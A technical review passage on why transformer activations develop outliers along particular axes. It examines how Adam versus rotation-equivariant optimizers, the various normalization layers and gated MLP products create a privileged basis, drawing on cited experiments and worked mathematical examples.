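In 2024, two researchers trained a 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. Excess kurtosis in the residual stream rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0 throughout training with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which was practical only because the model was so small.

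They described this as showing conclusively that Adam causes the privileged basis in transformer language models. That is nearly right for their own model, since they changed the optimizer, kept the architecture and data, and compared the models at equal loss. But the general claim rests on one small architecture and one unusually simple dataset. The SGD run also differed in length from the Adam run, and because it had no adaptive step sizes at all, the experiment can't separate the effect of adaptivity from the effect of the axes along which Adam adapts.

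*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses an optimizer called OrthoAdam. It draws a fixed random rotation for each set of weights, rotates the gradient, computes Adam's averages and step in the rotated basis, and rotates the step back. OrthoAdam has as many separate step sizes as Adam, but they apply along the rotated axes rather than the native ones.

They compared optimizers on GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters, trained on web text. All the models had a single gain in each normalization layer and a modified softmax. The usual softmax turns a head's attention scores into weights that must sum to 1, while the modified one lets the head attend to nothing. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

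| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (Adam without the average of gradients) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times the training | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times the training | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis to the Gaussian value with almost no loss in performance. This is better evidence than the SGD runs that Adam's choice of axes causes the high kurtosis, because OrthoAdam leaves the rest of Adam unchanged and needs no extra training.

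However, the result requires both changes to the architecture. With OrthoAdam, kurtosis was 381 when each coordinate had a separate gain, and 323 with a single gain and the usual softmax. In longer runs of the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 with the usual softmax, OrthoAdam lowered kurtosis from 142 to 20 on tokens after the first, but left it at 446 on the first token, which attracts most of the attention. In a Llama 2 model of similar size with the usual softmax, kurtosis on later tokens was about 170 with or without OrthoAdam. Combining OrthoAdam with the modified softmax lowered it to 6.9.

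The role of softmax is puzzling because it acts on attention scores, which don't change when the residual stream and the matrices that read from it rotate together. Softmax may make some activations very large, but it cannot determine which axis they lie on, so something else in those runs must have distinguished the native axes.

### Learning rate, epsilon and SOAP

He et al. varied the optimizer more gradually and measured size kurtosis. Lowering the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced the outliers without slowing convergence in their test. Raising ε, which makes Adam less adaptive for weights with small gradients, did the same. For a weight whose gradient is always 10⁻⁶, the ratio in Adam's step is about 0.99 with ε at 10⁻⁸, but about 0.09 with ε at 10⁻⁵. As ε grows, the steps become closer to proportional to the gradients, as in SGD.

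They also trained three versions of OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. The first, Pre-LN, is the standard design, with a LayerNorm before each attention and MLP layer. The second adds gates to attention, and the third, the Outlier Protected block, removes the standard normalization layers. The table shows size kurtosis after training, averaged over layers, for runs with the same peak learning rate.

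| Architecture | AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁸ | AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁵ | SOAP, ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 61.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 |
| Gated attention | 28.8 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| Outlier Protected | 12.0 | 6.0 | 1.2 |

In the Pre-LN model, SOAP reduced kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80, so the smaller outliers did not result from worse training. With gated attention, the gain was much smaller, and raising ε did as well as switching to SOAP. The architecture therefore affects how large the outliers become under a given optimizer. He and colleagues attribute the extreme outliers of large language models to the combination of normalization before each layer and separate step sizes for each weight.

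Two other comparisons make it less likely that some unrelated feature of SOAP explains its result. AdaFactor, another optimizer with per-coordinate scaling, also produced smaller outliers when it ran in the basis of Shampoo's eigenvectors instead of the native basis. In an image classifier where SGD and Adam converge at similar speeds, SGD again produced smaller outliers than Adam, so slow training can't explain SGD's advantage there.

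In a Pre-LN model with 7 billion parameters, kurtosis averaged over layers rose above 600. Raising ε to 10⁻⁵ kept the peak below 10 but made training much slower, which had not happened at 125 million parameters. He et al. left tests of SOAP and similar optimizers at the 7-billion-parameter scale to future work.

### Models trained with Muon

Muon is now common enough that measurements on Adam-trained models may not describe newer ones. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 were trained with it. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) adds Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a variant called MuonClip. But developers usually apply Muon only to weight matrices inside the network and train the embeddings with Adam. The embeddings write directly to the residual stream, so even a "Muon-trained" model usually has a component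 that Adam trains along the native axes.

The largest reported reduction in excess kurtosis comes from *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025). A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens had an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. Outliers are therefore avoidable well beyond toy scale, with only 2% training overhead. The result doesn't isolate Muon's effect, though, because the recipe also included a single gain per normalization layer and a learned projection that spreads out the embeddings' activations. These extra changes may have been essential, since OrthoAdam failed when each coordinate had its own gain.

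Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outliers*, trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with up to six optimizers, tuning the learning rate for each. Muon gave the lowest max-median ratio and Shampoo, which is rotation-equivariant, gave the highest. The ratio rose with the learning rate for every optimizer. Shampoo's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that large coordinates come only from per-coordinate step sizes. It also seems to conflict with He and colleagues' results for AdaFactor in Shampoo's eigenvectors, although the two studies used different architectures and measures, and Vlassis and colleagues measured near the model's output. A max-median ratio without a rotation control is also weak evidence about the axes.

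Switching to Muon late in training appears to have less effect than using it from the start. In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) found that large outliers remained when they fine-tuned an AdamW-trained image model with Muon. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares fine-tuning with Muon and Adam on eight benchmarks. Muon gave lower activation kurtosis on four, slightly higher on two and about the same on the other two. Pretraining with AdamW has already broken the rotational symmetry of the starting weights, and a rotation-equivariant optimizer does not tend to restore it.

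### How separate step sizes could favor an axis

Adam's first step moves every coordinate by the same amount, so it would not create an outlier. In the example, it turned a gradient that lay almost along one axis into a diagonal step. Over many steps, however, Adam favors weights whose gradients are consistent.

Suppose one weight has a constant gradient of 0.001, while the gradient of another alternates between +1 and −1. For the first weight, m and √v are both 0.001, so it moves by the full learning rate η at every step. For the second, √v is 1 and the positive and negative gradients nearly cancel in m, so it barely moves. If the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient along each new coordinate averages only 0.0007 but has a typical size of 0.7. Because Adam divides by the typical size, the steady movement along the original first direction falls to about 0.0014η per step, roughly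 700 times slower.

A weak but steady signal therefore grows much faster under Adam if it lies along its own axis than if it shares its axes with noise. SGD moves along the signal's direction at the same average speed in either basis. This could explain why outliers tend to keep the same coordinate for all inputs, since a constant offset is about the steadiest signal a network can learn. Kaul and colleagues report that the largest weights in their models are the ones that write to or read from the outlier coordinates, as expected if Adam made those weights grow unusually fast. But the two-weight example ignores how the layers interact, and the experiments with independent rotations suggest that this interaction produces most of the effect.

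He et al. expanded the change in kurtosis from one training step in powers of the learning rate, and found that the higher-order terms contributed most to the increase in kurtosis. This helps explain why large learning rates make outliers worse, but it does not predict which coordinates will grow or when they will stop growing.

Chavan and colleagues trace outliers to the largest singular values of the weight matrices. In two layers of SigLIP2, an image model, the top three singular components made up 95% and 99% of the largest activation, compared with 14% and 19% in the same layers of the older CLIP model. Rotating the basis does not change singular values, so a large one can explain why an activation vector is long but not why it points along a coordinate axis. Chavan and colleagues attribute this alignment to AdamW's per-weight scaling, but acknowledge that the precise geometric mechanism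 is poorly understood.

It's also unclear whether Adam aligns features with axes in general or only makes a few coordinates large. The optimizer comparisons rely mostly on kurtosis, which a few constant coordinates can raise on their own. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outlier coordinates are artifacts that represent nothing meaningful in the input. To test whether the other coordinates are also privileged, researchers could exclude the outliers and compare the remaining native axes with random rotations of them, both in models trained with Adam and in models trained with a rotation-equivariant optimizer.

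## Normalization layers

Elhage and colleagues' transformer still developed outliers when its normalization layers treated all directions alike. Outliers therefore don't require axis-dependent normalization, but normalization could still contribute to them in other ways. A standard normalization layer performs up to three operations with different symmetries: subtracting the mean of the coordinates, dividing the vector by its size, and multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain.

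### Dividing by the size of the vector

RMSNorm, which *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced, leaves out the mean subtraction. Without gains, it is

n(x) = x / √[(1/d) Σᵢ xᵢ²] = √d · x/‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. A rotation R preserves length, so n(Rx) = R n(x), and the next weight matrix W can absorb the rotation by becoming WRᵀ. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that the same holds with a single gain for all coordinates and with the small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by the root-mean-square therefore privileges no axis.

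Dividing by the vector's length rules out stretches, because they change lengths. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) has to restrict its argument from invertible maps to rotations when the model has normalization layers. *DOTResize* (2025), a method for making models narrower, avoids this restriction by splitting an invertible map into a rotation and a triangular matrix, then applying the rotation before the normalization and the triangular matrix after it.

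*KroQuant* (2026) tests numerically whether rotating vectors before normalization and undoing the rotation afterward changes the result. Across 32 random 64-dimensional vectors, the largest difference from direct normalization was 0.0000017 for RMSNorm, which is rounding error, and 0.92 for LayerNorm.

### Subtracting the mean

LayerNorm fails this test partly because subtracting the mean removes the vector's component along (1, ..., 1). *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes mean subtraction this way. Without gains, LayerNorm is n(Px), where P = I − (1/d)11ᵀ and 1 is the vector of ones.

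Subtracting the mean singles out the direction (1, ..., 1), which isn't an axis. This direction is equally far from every axis, at an angle of about 88 degrees when there are 768 coordinates, so *KroQuant* is misleading when it calls the mean "axis-aligned". LayerNorm without gains commutes with every rotation that keeps (1, ..., 1) in place. In three dimensions, a 60-degree turn around (1, 1, 1) sends the first axis to (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), and LayerNorm has the same form in the new axes as in the old ones. With 768 coordinates, such rotations have 293,761 continuous parameters, compared with 294,528 for all rotations.

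A small change to the weights makes even the few missing rotations available. As *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) notes, a network with LayerNorm is easy to convert to RMSNorm. If normalization comes before each layer, one can multiply every matrix and bias that writes to the residual stream by P. The stream then always has a mean of zero, so LayerNorm's mean subtraction has no effect.

Gupta and colleagues also passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models. On average, the activation vectors had almost no component along (1, ..., 1), even in two Llama models that use RMSNorm and so never subtract a mean. This supports their view that the subtraction is redundant, but it is little evidence about basis privilege, since a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is typically within about one degree of perpendicular to (1, ..., 1).

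### Gains before a layer and on the residual path

Write D for the diagonal matrix of gains and F for an attention or MLP layer. Most current transformers use pre-norm, which places normalization at the input of each layer:

x_new = x + F(D n(x)).

F first multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and W D n(x) = (WD) n(x), so the gains D can be folded into W. After that, the weights can absorb any rotation of the stream without changing the network's output. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models at low precision, folds in the gains before rotating a trained model.

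During training, however, D and W are separate parameters. Each entry of WD is a weight times a gain, like the product w = uv above, so even plain gradient descent is no longer rotation-equivariant. Of the four conditions for rotational symmetry, this violates the one on the optimizer step, although the function class is still symmetric. The effect may be large, since OrthoAdam removed the outliers from Kaul and colleagues' models only when each normalization layer had a single gain.

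The original transformer used post-norm, which places normalization after the addition:

x_new = D n(x + F(x)).

The next layer's weights can still absorb the gains D, but x_new also enters the next sum directly, without passing through a weight matrix. Rotating the stream by R would therefore require replacing D with RDRᵀ. For gains of 1 and 3 and a 45-degree rotation, this matrix has diagonal entries of 2 and off-diagonal entries of −1. A normalization layer stores only diagonal entries, so it can't represent this matrix. If all gains differ in absolute value, the only rotations the layer can accommodate are those that reorder coordinates or flip their signs. Post-norm thus privileges the stream's axes if coordinates have separate gains, but not if they share a single gain.

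Folding also fails when the gains depend on the input, as they do in AdaLN, a version of LayerNorm used in many image generators. No fixed weight matrix can absorb these gains, so *KroQuant* has to transform the activations during each run instead of rewriting the weights in advance.

### Standardizing each channel over a batch

BatchNorm, common in image classifiers, standardizes each coordinate (usually called a channel) over a batch of inputs. Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach (2021), in *Batch Normalization Orthogonalizes Representations in Deep Random Networks*, leave out the mean subtraction and write it as

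BN(M) = diag(MMᵀ)^(−1/2) M.

Here M has a row for each channel and a column for each input, and diag sets all off-diagonal entries to zero. Up to a constant, MMᵀ contains the channels' variances and covariances, so BatchNorm uses the variances and ignores the covariances.

BatchNorm depends on the axes because rotating the channels before it gives a different result from rotating them after. Suppose two uncorrelated channels have variances 4 and 1. BatchNorm scales both variances to 1, and the channels stay uncorrelated under any later rotation. If a 45-degree rotation comes first, both channels have variance 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5. BatchNorm then scales both variances to 1 but leaves a correlation of 0.6.

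If no channel is a weighted sum of the others, BatchNorm commutes with every rotation only when the activations are white (uncorrelated across channels, with equal variances), in which case it divides every channel by the same number. Normalizing with the full matrix MMᵀ instead of its diagonal, as (MMᵀ)^(−1/2) M, would remove the dependence on the axes for the same reason that Muon's step has none. Daneshmand and colleagues point out that inverting this matrix in every layer would take a lot of computation, so BatchNorm's axis dependence comes from a computational shortcut.

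They also prove that repeated BatchNorm layers make the vectors for different inputs nearly perpendicular in random linear networks. These vectors are the columns of M. Making them nearly perpendicular does not whiten the channels, and whitening is impossible when a batch has fewer inputs than the layer has channels.

After training, BatchNorm normally uses stored means and variances, so it scales and shifts each channel by fixed amounts. A neighboring weight matrix and bias can absorb these operations. Like pre-norm gains, BatchNorm affects the basis mainly through training.

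### Dynamic Tanh and Dynamic Erf

Dynamic Tanh (DyT), from 2025, replaces normalization with the function γ tanh(αx) + β, applied to each coordinate separately. Tanh is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, and α is a learned number shared by all coordinates. Dynamic Erf (Derf), from 2026, uses erf, a steeper S-shaped function, instead of tanh. Neither computes an average over coordinates, which reduces communication between chips when a model is split across them.

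DyT applies an elementwise activation function, tanh(αx), directly to the residual stream, so it privileges the stream's axes. Only reordering the axes or flipping their signs, with matching changes to the weights, still leaves the network's output unchanged. The effect depends on the size of the activations. Tanh is nearly linear around zero, where a rotation would make little difference, but it saturates for large inputs. With α = 0.5, it maps both 10 and 100 to almost exactly 1.

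The optimizer affects saturation. Abouzeid (2026), in *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?*, trained billion-parameter models for 1,000 steps with AdamW or Muon. In the last layer, 10% of Derf's outputs were saturated with AdamW and 83% with Muon, whose learning rate made the weights grow about twice as large as with AdamW. Derf's loss was 0.31 higher than RMSNorm's with AdamW and 0.97 higher with Muon. DyT's gap to RMSNorm instead fell, from 0.32 with AdamW to 0.22 with Muon. With Muon, lowering Derf's α from 0.5 to 0.3 closed about 80% of its gap to RMSNorm.

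The saturation figures suggest that Muon, which has no preferred axes of its own, can push activations into the range where an elementwise normalizer depends most on the axes, although Abouzeid did not measure alignment with the axes. A search for high kurtosis would miss this effect because full saturation lowers per-token kurtosis.

### Outliers with and without normalization

Earlier researchers had blamed outliers, including those in the language model BERT, on LayerNorm's gains and biases. He et al. tested this by training 130-million-parameter transformers on computer code with AdamW. Size kurtosis became large with LayerNorm, RMSNorm and RMSNorm without gains, in both pre-norm and post-norm designs. It was highest with gain-free RMSNorm, even though that layer treats all directions alike.

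They then removed normalization from the inputs of the attention and MLP layers. This usually makes training slower or less stable, so their Outlier Protected block makes two main changes to compensate. It multiplies each layer's output by a factor below 1 before adding it to the residual stream, and it prevents attention from collapsing onto a single token, usually by normalizing the queries and keys inside each head. At 1.2 billion parameters, the block matched the standard design's perplexity of 13.9. At 7 billion parameters, its kurtosis peaked below 10 over 6 billion tokens of training, compared with over 600 for the standard design, and the loss was about the same.

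The block combines several changes, and a step-by-step comparison at 130 million parameters suggests that removing normalization was not the most important one. The table gives the peak size kurtosis at the second block, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Normalization before attention and MLP layers | Peak size kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm with RMSNorm | Yes | 131.8 |
| Layer outputs scaled down | Yes | 46.4 |
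| Layer outputs scaled down, queries and keys normalized | Yes | 12.7 |
| Outlier Protected block | No | 4.3 |

More than 90% of the decrease in kurtosis occurred with all the usual normalization layers still in place. The final drop, from 12.7 to 4.3, is also uncertain because the 12.7 figure has a standard deviation of 10.2 across runs. Another variant kept normalization only before the query and key matrices and had a kurtosis of 64.0, so removing most of the normalization is not enough on its own to produce low kurtosis.

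In a vision transformer with LayerNorm, by contrast, average kurtosis peaked at about 20 and then fell below that of the Outlier Protected version by the end of training. Normalization therefore does not lead to lasting outliers in every task, even with AdamW.

### Outliers and similarity between inputs

He and colleagues connect outliers to how similar a layer's activation vectors are for different inputs. Let X have a row for each input and a column for each coordinate, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. The products between columns form the matrix XᵀX, and those between rows form XXᵀ. Both matrices have the same sum of squared entries. When all activation vectors have the same length, as they do after gain-free RMSNorm, this fact becomes

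size kurtosis + (1/d) Σᵢ≠ⱼ cᵢⱼ² = d × S.

Here cᵢⱼ is the average product of coordinates i and j over the inputs, and S is the average squared cosine similarity over all pairs of inputs. If the inputs' vectors become more similar, S rises, so either the kurtosis or the products between different coordinates must increase.

In AdamW-trained models, kurtosis and similarity rose together. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model with 2,048 coordinates, the layer with the worst outliers had a kurtosis above 1,000, and the average similarity between inputs peaked above 0.8 at about the same time. That similarity makes d × S at least about 1,300, so kurtosis accounted for a large part of that total. Scaling down the layers' outputs reduced both kurtosis and similarity. Adding a LayerNorm at the end of an Outlier Protected model raised both, but only in the last few blocks.

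He and colleagues acknowledge that the identity doesn't prove that similar inputs cause outliers. Suppose every input produces the same vector, so that S = 1. If that vector is (√d, 0, ..., 0), size kurtosis is d. If it is (1, 1, ..., 1), size kurtosis is 1, and the products between different coordinates make up the remaining d − 1. A rotation turns one vector into the other without changing S. Similarity between inputs therefore determines the total on the left side, but not how much of it is kurtosis.

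Their experiments with other optimizers show the same thing in trained networks. Compared with ordinary Adam and AdaFactor, SOAP and a version of AdaFactor run in Shampoo's eigenbasis produced activations that were more similar across inputs but had lower kurtosis. The products between different coordinates accounted for nearly all of the total.

### Outliers as a way to rescale other coordinates

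Researchers disagree about whether outlier coordinates are a side effect of training or serve a function. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that the outliers serve a function. One large coordinate increases the root mean square that RMSNorm divides by, which shrinks all the other coordinates.

In the earlier example with 999 ordinary coordinates and one equal to 20, RMSNorm multiplies each ordinary coordinate by about 0.85. If the outlier grows to 100, the factor falls to 0.30. The layer's gain can then suppress the outlier itself. In one of their models, the gain was as low as 0.004 on the outlier coordinate and close to 1 on most others. Qiu and colleagues also prove that if the outlier makes up a fraction r of the vector's length and its gain is at most ε times the largest gain, the root-mean-square of the layer's output is at most

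largest gain × √(1 − r² + ε²r²).

When ε is small, this limit falls as r grows. A network could therefore control the size of its normalized activations by changing one coordinate.

A test of this idea used models with 2 billion parameters, trained on 120 billion tokens. Some of these models used gated attention, which multiplies the attention output by learned factors that depend on the input. Gating reduces the extreme values that otherwise appear on a few special tokens. Clipping caps values in the residual stream at a fixed size.

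| Change to the standard model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Clipping at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Clipping at 100 | – | Training diverged |
| DyT instead of RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipping at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention, PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention, GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

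PreAffine multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor before RMSNorm, so a large factor can replace a large activation. GatedNorm multiplies each coordinate after RMSNorm by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input, which provides the rescaling directly. Both reduced the outliers and slightly improved the loss.

The clipping results are weaker evidence for persistent outlier coordinates than they appear. Clipping at 100 stopped the standard model from training, but that model also had extreme values on special tokens. With gated attention, even clipping at 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. DyT's poor result is also ambiguous, because removing RMSNorm removes its other training benefits as well as the rescaling. Adding gates to both the attention and DyT lowered the loss from 2.216 to 1.969, which fits the rescaling account.

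In a more informative comparison, Qiu and colleagues used a single gate for the whole vector. They report that it reduced persistent outliers about as much as separate gates did, while performance stayed close to the baseline. A single gate multiplies every coordinate by the same factor, so it adds no new source of basis privilege, and its effect on outliers supports the rescaling account. PreAffine and GatedNorm do add a source of basis privilege, because they multiply coordinates by separate factors that the neighboring weights generally can't absorb, so their smaller outliers are not evidence of a less privileged basis.

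Some models train well with small outliers or none, such as those trained with OrthoAdam or SOAP, which supports the view that outliers are a side effect. The Outlier Protected block also performed as well as the standard design without the normalization layers through which outliers are supposed to act, although its smaller layer outputs may provide another way to control size.

The GatedNorm results are consistent with either view. In a 24-billion-parameter model, GatedNorm reduced outliers and raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 54.8. Outliers are therefore dispensable, but they may still serve a function in models that have them. The two views are also compatible, since the optimizer could make a coordinate grow, and that coordinate could later become useful for rescaling. Qiu and colleagues leave open why training would need such rescaling.

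### Normalization combined with Adam

The native axes would not be a special place for outliers if outliers serve to rescale the other coordinates. RMSNorm's divisor depends only on the vector's length, so a large component in any direction would shrink the rest equally well. Separate gains for each coordinate could explain the alignment, because a gain can suppress an outlier without affecting other features only if the outlier lies on its axis. However, the next weight matrix can suppress a component in any direction, and kurtosis was highest in the model without gains.

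If normalization and the rest of the architecture encourage activation vectors to share a large component, Adam can make that component grow along a native axis because it uses a separate step size for each parameter. Normalization can therefore greatly increase the basis privilege that Adam creates, even if it is only a weak source of privilege by itself.

The 125-million-parameter models in He et al. fit this explanation. Replacing AdamW with SOAP lowered size kurtosis about tenfold in both the standard block and the Outlier Protected block, but the standard block had far larger outliers under AdamW. Part of that difference comes from the Outlier Protected block's other changes.

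In their image classifier, which gives a cleaner comparison, SGD produced smaller outliers than Adam at a similar training speed. Kurtosis was higher with normalization than without it for both optimizers, but with SGD and normalization it fell during training.

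## Gated MLP layers

Most current language models use gated MLP layers, which multiply two linear functions of the same input entry by entry. Leaving out biases, such a layer computes

f(x) = W_down(φ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x),

where φ is an elementwise activation function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each hidden unit has three weight vectors: a gate vector g and an up vector u, which are rows of W_gate and W_up, and an output vector o, which is a column of W_down. The unit's activation is φ(g·x)(u·x), and the layer adds that multiple of o to the residual stream.

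The common variants differ only in φ. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) defines GLU with a sigmoid, ReGLU with ReLU, GEGLU with GELU (a smoothed ReLU) and SwiGLU with Swish. Swish, also called SiLU, is z times the sigmoid of z. A bilinear layer has no activation function, so φ(z) = z. SwiGLU is standard in models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026).

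Any elementwise φ privileges the hidden axes. The bilinear layer omits φ and keeps only the product, so one can study it to find out whether the product privileges them too. Bilinear layers also perform nearly as well as SwiGLU layers in small language models. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained such models with each type of layer. After equal training time, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.336 with SwiGLU. On equal amounts of data, SwiGLU did slightly better, at 1.321.

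### Products and rotations

In a bilinear layer with two hidden units, W_gate x and W_up x might both equal (1, 0) for one input and (0, 1) for another. The elementwise products are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), which W_down can map to different outputs. If the gate and up vectors are both rotated by 45 degrees before multiplication, they become (0.71, 0.71) for the first input and (−0.71, 0.71) for the second. The product is then (0.5, 0.5) for both inputs, so their outputs are the same for any W_down.

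A short argument shows which changes of basis survive. Apply an invertible matrix A to the gate values a and another, B, to the up values b, and look for a matrix C that satisfies

(Aa) ⊙ (Bb) = C(a ⊙ b)

for all a and b. If a is nonzero only in entry i and b only in a different entry j, then a ⊙ b is zero, so A_ki B_kj must be zero for every row k. Row k of A has a nonzero entry somewhere, say in column i, so row k of B must be zero in every other column. The same reasoning with A and B exchanged shows that row k of A is also zero outside column i. Each matrix can therefore only reorder the units, in the same way for both, and rescale them. Entrywise multiplication privileges the hidden axes without any help from φ.

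The choice of φ determines which rescalings remain free.

| Layer | Free changes besides reordering units | Continuous choices per unit |
|---|---|---|
| GELU, no gate | None | 0 |
| ReLU, no gate | Positive rescaling | 1 |
| SwiGLU or GEGLU | Rescaling of u, including sign flips | 1 |
| ReGLU | Rescaling of u, including sign flips, and positive rescaling of g | 2 |
| Bilinear | Rescaling of g and u, including sign flips, and exchanging g with u | 2 |

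In every row, the output vector o has to compensate for the rescaling. For example, a SwiGLU layer computes the same function if u becomes ten times longer and o ten times shorter. This doesn't work for g, because SiLU(10z) is not 10 times SiLU(z), as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) explains that gated layers, unlike plain ones, allow sign flips because the flip acts on the up values, which never pass through φ. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) finds that the hidden layer of a SwiGLU block has permutation symmetry but not full rotation symmetry, and uses this to derive optimizers for those weights.

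The kurtosis of activation sizes across SwiGLU hidden units is not determined by the function the layer computes, because each unit's scale is arbitrary. Multiplying one unit's up-projection vector u by 1,000 and dividing its output vector o by 1,000 would make that unit an extreme outlier without changing the layer's output.

### Does the function determine the units?

The proof above assumes the gate and up values can vary independently. In a real layer, both come from the same input, so two sets of weights might compute the same function even if no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other.

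Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed describing bilinear layers with a third-order tensor, which is a three-way array of numbers. Output coordinate a of the layer is Σ T_abc x_b x_c, summed over all pairs of input coordinates b and c, with

T_abc = Σᵢ (oᵢ)_a (gᵢ)_b (uᵢ)_c.

Each hidden unit contributes one term, built from its three weight vectors. If the tensor can be split into such terms in only one way, it determines the units.

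For matrices, the corresponding split is never unique once it needs two or more terms, which is why the hidden layer of a linear network has no preferred axes. Three-way arrays are different. Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s that their split is unique, up to the order and scaling of the terms, if the vectors involved are varied enough. His measure of variety, now called Kruskal rank, is the largest number k such that any k vectors from a list are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A single pair of parallel vectors lowers the Kruskal rank to 1, however many other directions the list contains. For h hidden units, the condition is

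k_gate + k_up + k_out ≥ 2h + 2.

Suppose a layer has two squared units, x² and y², so that g equals u in each unit. If the units have output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), all three Kruskal ranks are 2. Their sum is 6, which just meets the condition, so the units are unique. If both units have the output vector (1, 0), the sum drops to 5. The layer then computes x² + y², and because a rotation preserves squared length,

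x² + y² = ((x + y)/√2)² + ((x − y)/√2)².

The same holds for every other angle, so these two units can be rotated freely. The product privileges the axes only to the extent that different units write to the output in different directions.

Wide layers can't meet Kruskal's condition. With d inputs and d outputs, no Kruskal rank exceeds d, so the condition can hold only if h is at most about 1.5d, as *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) notes. The small language models of Pearce and colleagues had 512 coordinates in the residual stream and 2,048 hidden units, so the three ranks add up to at most 1,536, but the condition requires a sum of at least 4,098. The decomposition may still be unique, because the condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary, as *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) explains.

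A more basic problem is that the function doesn't determine the whole tensor. For each output coordinate, the layer computes xᵀMx for some matrix M. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, which equals its own transpose, and an antisymmetric part, which equals minus its transpose. The antisymmetric part contributes zero because its term for x_b x_c cancels its term for x_c x_b, so only the symmetric part affects the output.

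The symmetric part of a single unit can be split in more than one way. Take an input with two coordinates, x and y, and a unit that multiplies them. Then

xy = ((x + y)/2)² − ((x − y)/2)².

For x = 3 and y = 1, this is 3 = 4 − 1. One gated unit therefore computes the same function as two squared units with opposite output vectors. There are infinitely many such pairs, because replacing x with sx and y with y/s on the right-hand side leaves the product unchanged for any nonzero s.

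Kruskal's theorem also doesn't apply once units are split into squares. The two squares from one unit have parallel output vectors, so k_out is 1. If the split has r terms, the three k-ranks sum to at most 2r + 1, but the theorem requires at least 2r + 2. It therefore can't be used to show that a bilinear layer's function determines its units, unless every unit is already a square.

Replacing the identity with an activation function removes this particular ambiguity. With SiLU, the unit SiLU(x)y is 0 at x = 0 and y = 2, but the two corresponding "squared" units differ by 0.46 at that point. The ambiguity nearly returns for large positive gate values, where the unit is close to bilinear (SiLU(5) is 4.97).

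### Eigenvectors instead of hidden units

Pearce and colleagues avoid the choice between decompositions by setting the hidden units aside. They choose an output direction, such as the one for the digit 5 in an image classifier, and combine the units' contributions to it in one symmetric matrix Q. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂, ..., with real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, ..., so the output in that direction is

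xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ·x)².

For the unit that computes xy, the eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the eigenvalues are ½ and −½, which reproduces the identity above. If the eigenvalues are distinct, the eigenvectors are unique up to sign. They depend on the layer's function and the chosen output direction, but not on which set of hidden units implements that function. If the layer's input rotates, the eigenvectors rotate with it.

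*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier workshop paper, explains that in MLPs with nonlinear activations "the neurons act as a privileged basis", so researchers can't switch to a basis of features or work easily with combinations of units. Dropping φ removes that obstacle because the tensor can be written in any basis. The hidden axes are still not arbitrary, though, because rotating the hidden values would break a bilinear layer. The eigenvector method works because it never needs to rotate them.

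In classifiers of handwritten digits, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues per digit had a noticeable size. The leading eigenvectors looked like strokes or whole digits, and keeping only a handful lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Across training runs, the leading eigenvectors had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Brown and colleagues found much weaker agreement between single units after reordering. However, this comparison favors the eigenvectors, because the pixels and digit classes give every network the same reference frame at its input and output, whereas hidden units have no shared frame.

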